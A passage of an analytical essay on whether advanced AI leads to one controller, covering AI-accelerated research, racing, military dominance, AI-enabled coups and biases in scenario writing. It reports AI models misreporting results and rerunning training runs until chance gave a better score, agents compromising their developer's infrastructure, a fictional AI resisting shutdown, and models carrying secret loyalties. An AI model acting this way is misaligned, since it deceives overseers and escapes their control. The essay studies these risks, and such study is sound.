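That last assumption is shakier than the table suggests, because capability is usually measured in a strange unit called effective compute, which counts improvements in algorithms and training as if they were extra computing power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the computing power behind the largest training runs grows about 4.5-fold a year, that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result about threefold a year, and that improvements made after the main training add roughly another factor of three. Together these increase effective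 compute more than thirtyfold a year. By this measure, GPT-4 was perhaps ten million times ahead of GPT-2, which OpenAI had released about four years earlier.

If growth were a thousandfold a year, a six-month lead would be a factor of about 32. Between GPT-2 and GPT-4, growth was ten million-fold in four years, or about 56-fold a year, so a lead that size would have been about ten months. The leader would have a clearly better model, but it isn't obvious that it could defeat anyone's army with it. Growth would have to be much faster than a thousandfold a year, in these units, before a lead of a few months looked decisive.

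### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

The best evidence on the first two steps comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 studying Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores on an index of many benchmarks have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

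Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the current acceleration, and tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80 percent of it. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

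Outsiders can check only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The estimate also ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and it falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when the data include models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR for that drop, neither of which implies that Anthropic is pulling away from its competitors. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

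Doubling the pace of progress squares the factors in the table. If capability used to triple each year, it now grows ninefold, and a two-month lead gives the leader 1.4 times its rival's capability instead of 1.2 times. If it used to grow thirtyfold, it now grows 900-fold, and the same lead gives 3.1 times instead of 1.8. The acceleration so far makes a two-month lead somewhat more valuable but not decisive.

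It does imply that researchers are getting a great deal of help. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the study, calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that for total progress to double, methods must improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. This is because effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gains from better methods, and AI help mostly improves the methods. The growth rates in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* give a factor of 2.7. Cotra widens the range to 2 to 3 because METR's figures are uncertain.

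Finding better methods takes both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power grows no faster than before, speeding up discovery by a factor of 2 to 3 takes 4 to 9 times as much labor, the square of the speedup. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra suggests the labor multiple may currently be around 10. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, similarly argues that thinking twice as fast would not have let the physicists at Los Alamos build an atomic bomb in half the time.

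The effect of a tenfold increase in labor depends on the model's assumptions, especially on how easily thinking can replace experiments. Code output is a poor check on that effect because the rest of a researcher's job may be a bottleneck, a possibility Kwa raises in discussing Anthropic's report of an eightfold rise in code. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and now took none, the researcher could finish at most twice as many projects, however much code the AI wrote.

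The most disputed part is what happens next. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts the pace several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, although Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. But Cotra's reasoning also implies that AI help has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace of progress, since each new idea is harder to find than the last.

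AI working alone does much worse. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave 3,000 hours of processor time each to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 and asked them to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. Epoch compared the results with a method recently published by human researchers, which neither model had seen and in which an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15 percent once Epoch accounted for how slowly it ran. Fable 5's method did not improve performance, although its write-up reported an improvement.

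Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Fable 5's write-up mentioned this only in passing, and Sol's left it out. The training data for two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, probably included the human method. They still didn't match it, so the idea was hard to carry out even when it was already known.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that most tests of automated research are too narrow, because they use tasks where success is easy to verify. In each of its two case studies, agents were given the central question of an unpublished paper, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

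These failures are compatible with METR's finding because the tests measured whether AI could complete a research project by itself, while METR studied a company whose human researchers choose the problems, throw out bad results and hand much of the rest to AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar division of labor. By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organization were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every human workday. But people still set the priorities, and more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

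The newest reports don't change that picture much. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 20, 2026) reported that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Ten days later, the *Technical primer* from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) noted that people still judge which ideas to pursue and that progress could slow down as well as speed up. The companies expect to go much further. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of a model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 above 60 percent, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported.

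The first step is partly complete, and the second has probably begun. But OpenAI and Anthropic are both automating their research in similar ways. If everyone speeds up together, the leader would have to keep its discoveries to itself to become the single winner.

### Whether a leader can stay ahead

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects a 2008 exchange of blog posts in which the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about whether an AI takeoff would be local or global. In a local takeoff, one project improves itself so quickly that it leaves everyone else behind. In a global takeoff, many projects improve together by trading with and learning from one another.

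Hanson opened with UberTool, an imaginary company that has found a set of tools useful for improving one another. It plans to keep the improvements secret until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working, and then offered a real case that came close to UberTool. In 1962 Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help build better tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart never claimed the team would take over the world, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s.

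Hanson thought Engelbart would have failed even if he had seen modern software. Useful tools need "thousands of small insights", which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. No small team can produce them all, and its competitors can also use the insights it gets from others.

Hanson also listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others. Gaps grow when past wins help a firm win again, or when quality depends on a few crucial choices. They shrink when competitors can copy one another, share standards or need one another's products. Hanson believed that farming and industry had produced smaller gaps than earlier transitions, mainly because information had come to leak more easily.

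Yudkowsky accepted the list but put most weight on cumulative advantage and on what he called recursivity, or how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own next round. He thought these explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart's team had not. Hanson was unsure what recursivity meant and didn't see why AIs would have more cumulative advantage than teams of people with tools.

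METR's findings support Yudkowsky on one point. Engelbart's tools did not make his team radically more productive, even at improving the tools, but Anthropic's tools apparently do this for its staff. However, recursive improvement produces a single winner only if it works much better for one competitor than for the rest. Several companies now have AI that helps build AI, so the situation looks more like Hanson's community of tool builders than like UberTool.

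Discoveries can leak in many ways. Employees change jobs and researchers publish. A competitor can also use distillation, which means training a cheaper model on the answers of a better one. The leader can limit distillation by keeping its best model private, but then it gives up sales that could pay for more chips. Hanson's hypothetical company UberTool had the same problem, which he solved by letting it sell a few minor patents.

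Leading companies seem to hold some things back. Anthropic said its redactions from the METR study were aimed at information that "could accelerate other AI developers". It also has internal models more advanced than its public ones, and METR's estimate of the acceleration depends partly on them. In a June 2026 thread that Willison (2026) quotes, the programmer Jeremy Howard complained that Anthropic uses its best model for its own frontier research while hindering others who try to do the same. He said this increases the imbalance of power.

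Theft is harder to prevent with policy alone. A model's weights are files, and a thief who copies them catches up on the day of the theft. The benefit fades quickly if growth is fast. With growth of a thousandfold a year, a model stolen two months ago is behind the leader's newest one by a factor of 3.2, unless the thief has the computing power and skill to improve it as quickly. A single theft may not be enough for a rival to keep up, but a spy who sends home each new model would keep the rival level with the leader.

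Even a perfectly secret project needs chips and time for experiments. OpenAI expects computing power to become a more important limit as AI removes other limits. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that worldwide additions to AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. That is slow compared with the growth rates in an intelligence explosion. Proponents of the dominance doctrine reply that AI could design faster chips and speed up their production. But chip factories take years to build, and suppliers would have good reasons to sell to more than one customer.

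If computing power is the main limit on AI progress, whoever has the most chips is more likely to win than whoever has a two-month lead. That favors the largest countries and companies and makes a surprise victory by a small project much less likely.

### Turning capability into control

According to Amadori and colleagues, proponents expect that if one project gets far ahead, its AI will provide decisive military capabilities, including coordinated drone swarms, new weapons of mass destruction, missile defenses and cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate. Aschenbrenner believed the advantage would be decisive "even against nuclear deterrents", because better sensors could find and target missiles, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each missile.

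That is a very demanding standard. If a rival has 300 nuclear warheads and the leader's attacks and defenses stop each one independently with 99 percent probability, the chance of stopping them all is only about 5 percent, and on average three get through. For a 95 percent chance of stopping every warhead, the leader's chance of missing each one could be no higher than about 1 in 5,800.

Warheads wouldn't fail independently. A cyberattack on the command system might ground all 300 or none. But the leader could not rehearse such an attack against the real system, so it would have to risk its cities on an untried plan. It would also have to test and manufacture missile defenses, and according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, AI should speed up progress least in fields that need slow or expensive experiments. A leader might therefore have vastly better software for years before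 its rivals' missiles stopped being a threat.

Rivals would also have time to act first. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to model a race between the United States and China. In the basic game, cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the equilibrium is for both countries to sabotage each other. Adding "wonder weapons" or the option of a preemptive strike makes the competition more unstable, while adding shared dangers, such as AI that escapes control, can create conditions for cooperation.

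Sabotage could work without destroying the leading project, since it only has to delay the project by the length of its lead. Such delays already happen by accident. After its own agents compromised its research infrastructure in July 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. A rival that caused four such pauses could erase a two-month lead.

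A foreign government would find it hard to know when to strike an AI project. Much of the evidence of acceleration at Anthropic is secret, and even METR, with extraordinary access, was very uncertain what it meant. A government might attack a project that posed no threat, or wait until it was too late to stop one that did. Limited sabotage might also achieve little. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models in August, about 85 percent of the computing power this freed went to other models.

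The last step, stopping every rival, depends partly on what the leader wants. Some proponents hope for a bargain instead of an attack. In Aschenbrenner's version, the United States would wait until it was clearly going to win, then offer China noninterference and a share of the benefits in exchange for accepting limits on advanced AI. China would keep its government but lose its ability to challenge the leader. This could be a singleton if the leader could enforce the limits permanently.

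### Routes that need no sudden jump

The dominance doctrine relies on a fast takeoff, but Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, argued in 2019 that a slow one could also give someone a decisive strategic advantage. The advantage depends on how much technology changes during the lead. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that advanced AI will bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years. At ten times the historical pace, a two-year lead would be equivalent to a twenty-year lead today, and an army with 2026 technology would have a large advantage over one with 2006 technology.

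The objection about leaks is stronger here, because the leading project has to keep its lead through two years of spying, hiring and trade, and rivals would have plenty of warning. Kokotajlo shows that slow progress doesn't rule out a single controller, but his argument still requires the leading project to keep secrets for longer than AI companies usually do.

A country could also outgrow the rest of the world without attacking anyone. Suppose it produces a quarter of the world's output, and AI and robots do most of the work, so its economy grows 30 percent a year while everyone else's grows 3 percent. It would produce 90 percent of world output after about 14 years and 99 percent after about 25. The other countries wouldn't become poorer, and they might not see a reason to start a war in any particular year.

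This route works only if the gap in growth rates lasts. If the leading country sells its robots abroad, or others copy them, growth will speed up everywhere. But the United States has a head start in computing power. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72 percent of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 percent to China. Their figures are based on where the chips went and don't show who controls them.

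Nationalization could turn such a national lead into a lead for one project. As long as several American companies divide the chips, none of them has close to a seven-to-one advantage over China. If the government merged them, one project would have almost all of their computing power, and domestic competition would end. The merger would also frighten other countries, which might cooperate against the project or attack before the merger was complete.

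A small group could also seize a state that is already powerful. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) point out that even dictators depend on soldiers to fight for them and officials to carry out their orders, and both can refuse. AI that can replace these people removes that check. They consider heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects the most likely plotters, and think a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

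It identifies three features of advanced AI that would raise the risk:

- Institutions could build an AI workforce that is loyal to their leader personally.
- Developers could give AI systems secret loyalties that are hard to detect.
- A few people could get exclusive access to AI that is better than top human experts at weapons development, strategy or hacking.

*Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025) describes three ways a group could take power. The group could turn an existing army against the government, build its own AI-controlled force, or win office legally and use AI to dismantle the checks on its power.

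A coup requires much less than a decisive strategic advantage over the world. The plotters only have to beat their domestic opponents, and AI a few months ahead of what the courts, police and legislature have might be enough. Giving these institutions similar AI would remove much of the advantage. It wouldn't help against secret loyalties, though, because hidden instructions in a model become more useful to whoever wrote them as more institutions adopt that model.

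A coup in one country also leaves the others independent. It leads to a single controller only if the captured state is already dominant or later becomes dominant, perhaps by outgrowing its rivals. The coup risk and the dominance doctrine therefore reinforce each other. Amadori and colleagues point out that a state that wins the AI race may be unable to stay stable internally, so the people who end up in control may not be the ones who won.

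Finally, rivals could merge, as the two AIs in *AI 2027* do when they design Consensus-1. Governments could do this by treaty if each preferred a share of the future to a risky race. Yudkowsky made the related point in 2008 that competitors who can make and keep binding agreements to share the proceeds will end up less unequal. A merger avoids the problems of secrecy and nuclear retaliation because no party has to defeat another. But each party has to give up the means to break the agreement later, including its own AI program, and trust that the others have done the same. AI might make this easier by monitoring data centers and factories, if the parties could agree on whose AI to use.

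## Whether scenario writing favors a single winner

An author with good arguments for a single controller can still choose that ending because it is the easiest to write. A story can follow only a few characters, and a world with one winner is simpler to work out than a world with ten. Vivid detail also makes a story more convincing but less likely to come true. If these pressures are strong, stories will end with one controller more often than their authors' arguments justify.

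Only four of the 25 endings counted earlier have a single controller, so the pressures can't be overwhelming everywhere. But the think tanks behind many of those endings sorted futures into types and then explained how each could happen. The *AI 2027* team worked forward, choosing the most plausible next event at each step, and each choice was another chance for convenience to affect the story.

### Few characters

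*AI 2027* follows one leading company, OpenBrain, and explains that the company is fictional to avoid singling out a real one. That justifies the fictional name but not the company's lead of three to nine months, because the scenario could have used three fictional companies that were level.

Extra actors make a scenario harder to write, though, because the writer has more relationships to track. Three actors form three pairs, five form ten, and ten form 45. Any pair might trade, merge, spy on each other or go to war. One commenter on a later story by the same team wanted it to name the real companies and counted four or five American developers at the frontier. Since each might behave differently in the lead, the commenter thought there were five scenarios to consider instead of one.

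A scenario with few actors can still end without a single winner. The CNAS study follows only two countries, and both have AGI in its last phase. But a scenario with few actors leaves out third parties who might sell chips to the runner-up, hire the leader's researchers or form an alliance against the leader. Such actions are some of the main reasons to expect a leader to fail, so leaving them out probably favors the leader.

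### A closer race with a similar ending

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) comes close to being a natural experiment. The group behind *AI 2027* wrote it with a writer in MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers. The story keeps the *AI 2027* setting but gives OpenBrain only a one-month lead over two American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs. China starts six months behind and catches up.

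If *AI 2027* ended with a single controller because of OpenBrain's lead, the closer race should have ended differently. For a while, several powers do remain. NeuroMorph merges into Elaris, and the American government then merges OpenBrain into Elaris. By December 2027, the United States and its AI face two hostile AIs, one influential in China and the other running in more than a dozen countries that have refused American terms. Neither side wants to risk a war.

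The three AIs make a deal and design a fourth, Consensus-1, to enforce it. By the end of 2028, Consensus-1 runs on most of the world's AI chips. Over the following decades, countries join a world government led by the United States, while the two hostile AIs receive three quarters of outer space. Several parties hold power in this world, but all of them are subject to one enforcer, so this arrangement looks like a singleton in Bostrom's sense.

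The author was surprised that the ending was so similar to the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. The author had first tried an ending without Consensus-1, then one where Consensus-1 enforced a treaty protecting many nations' interests. Both "ran into various problems", which the commentary doesn't describe. The author didn't know whether the similarity came from "a lack of imagination" or from "some genuinely interesting feature of reality".

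Scenarios may end with a single winner because of how rivals behave in reality, rather than how scenarios are written. Rivals may prefer a deal to a war but be unable to trust one another to keep it. In the story, either side might later become strong enough to break the agreement and win. The rivals first use mass surveillance and shut down most of the world's AI data centers, but this is too expensive to continue for long. So they create a power stronger than any of them to enforce the deal, much as people accept a government to stop their neighbors from stealing.

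That argument doesn't depend on the story, and it supports the idea that rivals could merge under a single controller. But it assumes that the balance between the rivals is unstable. The United States and the Soviet Union kept arms control agreements for years without forming a common government, partly because neither expected to become invulnerable within months.

The experiment is weak, for reasons that mostly favor the lack-of-imagination explanation. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who both worked on *AI 2027*, were heavily involved in choosing the events. The author took the idea of Consensus-1 from *AI 2027*, and the forced merger of American companies also resembles one in that scenario. The new story also differs in more than the size of the lead. OpenBrain's AI resists being shut down, the American government is more competent, and building an AI that shares its developers' goals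 is somewhat easier.

The author also admits following the branch where the deal holds largely because it was "more tractable to model". The deal might instead have collapsed into a world war, and the author found it hard to say which outcome was more likely. This is rare direct evidence that ease of writing shaped a plot. It isn't clear that this choice changed the number of winners, since the abandoned branch was an attempted takeover, which might also have left one power in control.

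Kokotajlo found the upheaval followed by a grand treaty "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic". He took it seriously anyway because similar things happen quite often in the group's tabletop exercises, in which participants play out a crisis. This is useful evidence because several players are less likely than one author to steer toward a convenient ending. But Kokotajlo doesn't give a count of how often it happens, and the same group runs the exercises.

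### Detail and probability

Adding a detail to a prediction can never make it more likely, because the detail also has to come true. Yet people often judge the more detailed prediction to be more likely. In the best-known demonstration, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about social justice as a student. They asked 142 undergraduates whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent chose the second answer, even though every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

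They found the same effect among people who forecast for a living. In July 1982 they questioned 115 participants, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would suspend relations. The typical estimates, measured by geometric means, were:

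| Event in 1983 | Estimate |
| --- | --- |
| Suspension of relations | 0.14% |
| Invasion of Poland and suspension of relations | 0.47% |

The more detailed event was rated more than three times as likely as the simpler one, even though it could not be more likely. Students made the same mistake with natural disasters. They gave a 2.2 percent chance to a flood that drowned more than a thousand people somewhere in North America, and a 3.1 percent chance to an equally deadly flood caused by an earthquake in California.

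Later studies have found the effect in many populations and tasks, according to *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy*, a paper on how people judge probabilities. In *Burdensome Details*, Yudkowsky applied it to futurists and warned that they might produce "unconscionably plausible and detailed future histories". He is also one of the best-known advocates of the view that a single AI could quickly take over, so the warning doesn't come only from critics of that view.

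Psychologists disagree about how often the effect is really an error. *Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy* points out that participants know little about Linda and that the experimenters might know more. Participants may therefore take an added detail as a hint. Similarly, the mention of Poland may have reminded some forecasters in Istanbul of a way for relations to break down. The two groups' answers can't both be right, but the experiment doesn't show whether the detailed forecast was too high or the simple one too low. A detailed AI scenario could likewise correct a reader's underestimate or create an overestimate.

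Nothing in these experiments is specific to a single winner, so a detailed story about twenty rival AI companies should also seem too likely. Philip Tetlock's research on expert forecasts supports this. Econlib (2006) describes how Tetlock tested the methods of scenario consultants, who ask clients to imagine several futures and write a full story for each. Open-minded experts usually forecast better than others, but not in this test. According to CXO Advisory's summary of Tetlock's book, the danger for such experts is confusion, in which the probabilities of the alternatives "sum to more than one".

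Suppose someone reads a detailed story about each of three futures, then puts the probability of a single controller at 50 percent, two rival powers at 45 percent and many powers at 30 percent. Scaling these down from a total of 125 percent to 100 gives 40, 36 and 24 percent, which removes the inflation if each story raised its probability by the same proportion. If the reader has seen only the story about the single controller, scaling doesn't fix the estimates, because it also lowers the other two, which were never inflated.

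Tversky and Kahneman also noticed that scenarios favor an outcome that comes from a sequence of likely steps, such as a plan's success, over an equally probable outcome that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as the plan's failure. If a project needs seven steps to take over the world and has a 90 percent chance of completing each one it reaches, it succeeds with probability 0.9⁷, or 48 percent. Failure is slightly more likely, at 52 percent, but it can happen at any of the seven steps, and the chance of it happening at any particular one is at most 10 percent. An author who chooses the most likely event at each step will always write about a takeover.

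This is the best reason to think that the method used for *AI 2027* favors a single winner, but it applies only if each step is more likely than not. If one of the seven steps had a 30 percent chance, the most plausible story would stop before that step, and the same method would leave out the remaining chance of a takeover.

### Stories chosen for their impact

Authors sometimes choose a scenario because it is important, even if they think it unlikely, as Pavel and colleagues did. Readers then select again by sharing some scenarios and ignoring others.

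Hanson suggested how that second choice might work in the 2012 post *We Add Near, Average Far*, reprinted in the collection *Our Thinking*. People who pay little attention to a subject tend to average the arguments they hear instead of adding them up, so hearing a weak argument alongside a strong one makes the case less convincing to them. Hanson guessed that the futurists who get the most attention therefore repeat one clear idea, while the most accurate ones probably use hundreds of clues, many of them weak.

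"One project improves itself and wins" and "technology always spreads" are equally clear ideas, though opponents of the first have to discuss leaks, chip supplies, alliances and antitrust law. If Hanson is right, public debate will overrepresent both and underrepresent mixed outcomes, such as a world where chips are concentrated and applications are not. His guess is about which ideas become famous, and a famous idea can still be correct.

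### How people imagine distant futures

Hanson's essays make narrower claims than the one critics sometimes cite them for, that people imagine distant futures as too centralized. In "Abstract/Distant Future Bias", a November 2008 post from the debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson drew on a review in *Science* of experiments about psychological distance. In these experiments, people thought more abstractly about things distant in time, space or social connection. Students, for example, were more confident that an experiment would confirm a theory if they expected the experiment to happen further in the future.

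From this Hanson inferred that people who imagine distant futures will be overconfident, rely too much on theories and trends, and neglect variation. He predicted that they will expect events to unfold uniformly across large regions and tend to see history as a march toward a global conflict with "an alien united *them*". A unified enemy is similar to a hostile AI singleton but not the same as a single ruler. None of the experiments Hanson quotes asked about the distribution of power.

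Hanson added that a bias toward seeing things a certain way doesn't mean they aren't that way. Yudkowsky objected that Hanson had still gone too far by suggesting the opposite future, with trillions of varied creatures living peacefully in uncoordinated local cultures. He argued that if people are biased toward a future with nine features, the real future might lack only one of them, not all nine. Hanson replied that the bias doesn't stop after one feature, and that people seem inclined to keep adding compatible elements. He acknowledged that neither of them had data that tested this directly.

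An earlier essay, *Dreams of Autarky* (Hanson 1999), gives even less support to critics who want to show a bias toward centralization, because several of its examples involve dispersed power. Hanson argued that futurists expect too much autarky, or self-sufficiency. Hanson thought they underrate the worldwide division of labor that made people rich because human cells, minds and ancestral tribes were fairly independent. The essay's examples include a "local singularity", much the same idea as the local takeoff in Hanson's later debate with Yudkowsky, as well as space colonies, private law and refrigerator-sized factories that can make almost any product.

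If Hanson was right, forecasters will overpredict both a lone AI project that outgrows the rest of the world and a self-sufficient village. Both scenarios mistakenly assume that one group can stop depending on everyone else. A local singularity would require a field in which progress depends only on advances that one small group could keep producing, and those advances would have to be enough for world domination. Hanson wrote that the world had not yet seen such a technology.

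*Re: Dreams of Autarky*, a 1999 response to the essay, offered a simpler explanation than evolution, which is that a complicated world is easier to think about if you ignore most of its connections and concentrate on one part. This fits what the 2026 story's author said about choosing the more tractable branch.

Correcting for autarky can also lead to wrong forecasts. Hanson put human-level conversational AI on the same list and expected software to become collectively much smarter than people "long before" any single module could pass for a person in conversation. General-purpose language models could pass for a person before that happened. Hanson's argument still applies to how companies make these models, since even the leading developers depend on chips, machines and research from many countries.

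### A state that nobody leaves

Defenders of single-controller scenarios have a reply that doesn't depend on psychology. A singleton may be an "absorbing state", which mathematicians define as one that a process can enter but never leave. A world with many powers can become a singleton in any year, but a singleton that can block every threat doesn't become a world with many powers again. Even if the yearly chance is small, it accumulates. If h is the chance in each year and n the number of years:

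probability of a singleton within n years = 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ

If a singleton has a constant 1 percent chance of appearing each year, the probability that one has appeared is about 40 percent after 50 years and 63 percent after 100. Scenarios that cover centuries should therefore include a singleton more often than scenarios that cover a decade, even if their authors have no bias. Writing step by step can also produce the opposite error, too few singletons. An author who picked the most likely outcome for each of those hundred years would never include one, because each year has a 99 percent chance that none appears.

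The calculation assumes that a singleton is permanent and that the yearly chance never falls toward zero. Changing either assumption makes a large difference:

| Assumptions | After 5 years | After 50 years | After 100 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% each year, permanent | 5% | 40% | 63% |
| 1% each year, but each singleton has a 2% yearly chance of collapse | 5% | 26% | 32% |
| 1% at first, halving every ten years, permanent | 4% | 14% | 14% |

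A singleton is permanent partly by definition, since an agency that rivals could easily overthrow would not be one. But an agency that can block today's threats may not be able to block those of the next century. A world government could split in a civil war, or its leaders could decide to dissolve it. The collapse of past empires is only weak evidence that an AI singleton would collapse, because those empires had neighbors who could invade them and rulers who died, and an AI singleton might have neither. Assuming a 2 percent yearly chance of collapse gives it an average life of fifty years, which may be far too low an estimate.

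The assumption about the yearly chance is more doubtful. If the danger comes from one project making a sudden leap, it should be greatest while AI is changing fastest and smaller once several powers have AI near the limits of what is possible. Rivals could also use the intervening years to build defenses. In the last row of the table, the probability levels off at about 14 percent, no matter how many years pass. However, new technologies might keep creating opportunities to take over, and only one attempt would have to succeed.

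Even if both assumptions hold, the reply gives little support to *AI 2027*, which reaches a single controller about five years after its publication. At 1 percent a year, the chance over five years is about 5 percent. A 50 percent chance would require a yearly chance of about 13 percent, and that higher rate would need a justification. The reply supports Bostrom's singleton hypothesis much more, because that hypothesis sets no date.

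Proponents of an intelligence explosion could respond that calendar years are the wrong unit for measuring the risk. If AI fits a century of technological progress into ten years, and each year's worth of progress carries a 1 percent risk, then the risk over the decade is 63 percent. This argument holds only if the risk grows with the pace of technology. The risk from new weapons probably does, but treaties, elections and factory construction may not speed up nearly as much.

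### Biases toward many powers

Scenario writers can also make power look too dispersed. The easiest future to write keeps today's governments, companies and attitudes and adds better technology. Hanson observed that people who expect rapid change can accuse those who expect modest change of wishful thinking, since expecting modest change excuses them from thinking about rapid change. In the 1990s, many enthusiasts expected the internet to decentralize power more than it did.

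Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds this kind of error in scenarios without a single winner. He objects that two accounts of slow catastrophe, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, extrapolate present trends and take present attitudes for granted. In these accounts, society slides toward disaster without serious opposition, and every feedback makes matters worse. Jedlička expects people to organize, resist and fight over AI, so trends may reverse or suddenly change direction.

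Political conflict could disperse power or concentrate it. A protest movement might break up the largest AI companies, or a frightened government might nationalize and merge them. An author who leaves it out therefore misses possible routes to a single controller as well as obstacles to one.

Jedlička also thinks the largest disruptions may come from people's expectations about advanced AI, before the technology arrives. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers ruin a sound bank because they believe it is about to fail. Governments have a reason to merge their AI companies and race if they believe the first country to build superintelligence will rule the world, but a reason to hold back if they believe rivals will sabotage any project that gets too far ahead. By spreading such beliefs, a widely read scenario can make the ending it describes more or less likely.

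## The computer utility forecasts of the 1960s

Critics of single-controller scenarios cite the 1960s forecasts of a "computer utility", a metered service that large central machines would supply over telephone lines. Some of the forecasters had helped build the first systems of this kind, and the best economic data of the time supported their predictions.

### How time-sharing worked

Around 1960, programmers used computers through batch processing. They punched their programs onto cards, and an operator ran the programs one after another. This kept an expensive machine busy, but programmers waited several hours or days for their results, as the computer scientist John McCarthy recalled in *Old and New Models of the Computerized World of the Future* (1984). A programmer who had misplaced a comma had to start again.

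Time-sharing let many people use one computer at once, each from a terminal like an electric typewriter. The computer worked on one person's request for a fraction of a second, then moved on to the next. If a user gives a command every 20 seconds and the computer needs 0.2 seconds to carry it out, that user takes 1 percent of the machine's time, and dozens of people can share it without noticing one another. In *Reminiscences on the history of time sharing* (1983), McCarthy defined time-sharing as an operating system that lets each user behave "as though he were in sole control of a computer".

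Nobody could afford to give each programmer a real computer. In a 1959 memo to a colleague at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), McCarthy argued that sharing a computer was the only affordable way to get quick responses, and that better facilities could help people get programs working about five times as fast. MIT first demonstrated its time-sharing system in November 1961, and by 1963 it was running stably on a large scale, according to the IEEE Computer Society's *Compatible Time-Sharing System (1961-1973)* (2011).

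A company can buy a computer and time-share it among its own staff without a utility, which sells computing to outsiders. Many people in the 1960s expected time-sharing to lead to utilities.

### What the forecasters expected

McCarthy described the computer utility in a lecture at MIT in 1961. *The Cloud Imperative* (Garfinkel, 2011) quotes McCarthy's prediction that computing "may someday be organized as a public utility", as the telephone system was. Subscribers would pay only for the capacity they used, and some might sell services to others. McCarthy set no date for the utility, but later admitted having expected time-sharing to be the dominant way to use computers by 1965.

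In *The Computers of Tomorrow*, an article for The Atlantic, Greenberger (1964) wrote that, barring unforeseen obstacles, an online service sold by an "information utility" might be as common by 2000 as the telephone was in 1964. Greenberger, who taught management at MIT, imagined cards replacing cash, an automated stock exchange and shopping from home.

Greenberger also thought the fixed costs of a computer utility might justify a regulated monopoly. Computation can't be stored, so a utility needs enough machines for the busiest hour, and it also needs an enormous program to run the service. If private companies supplied the service instead, he thought "one or two firms of giant proportions" would probably dominate.

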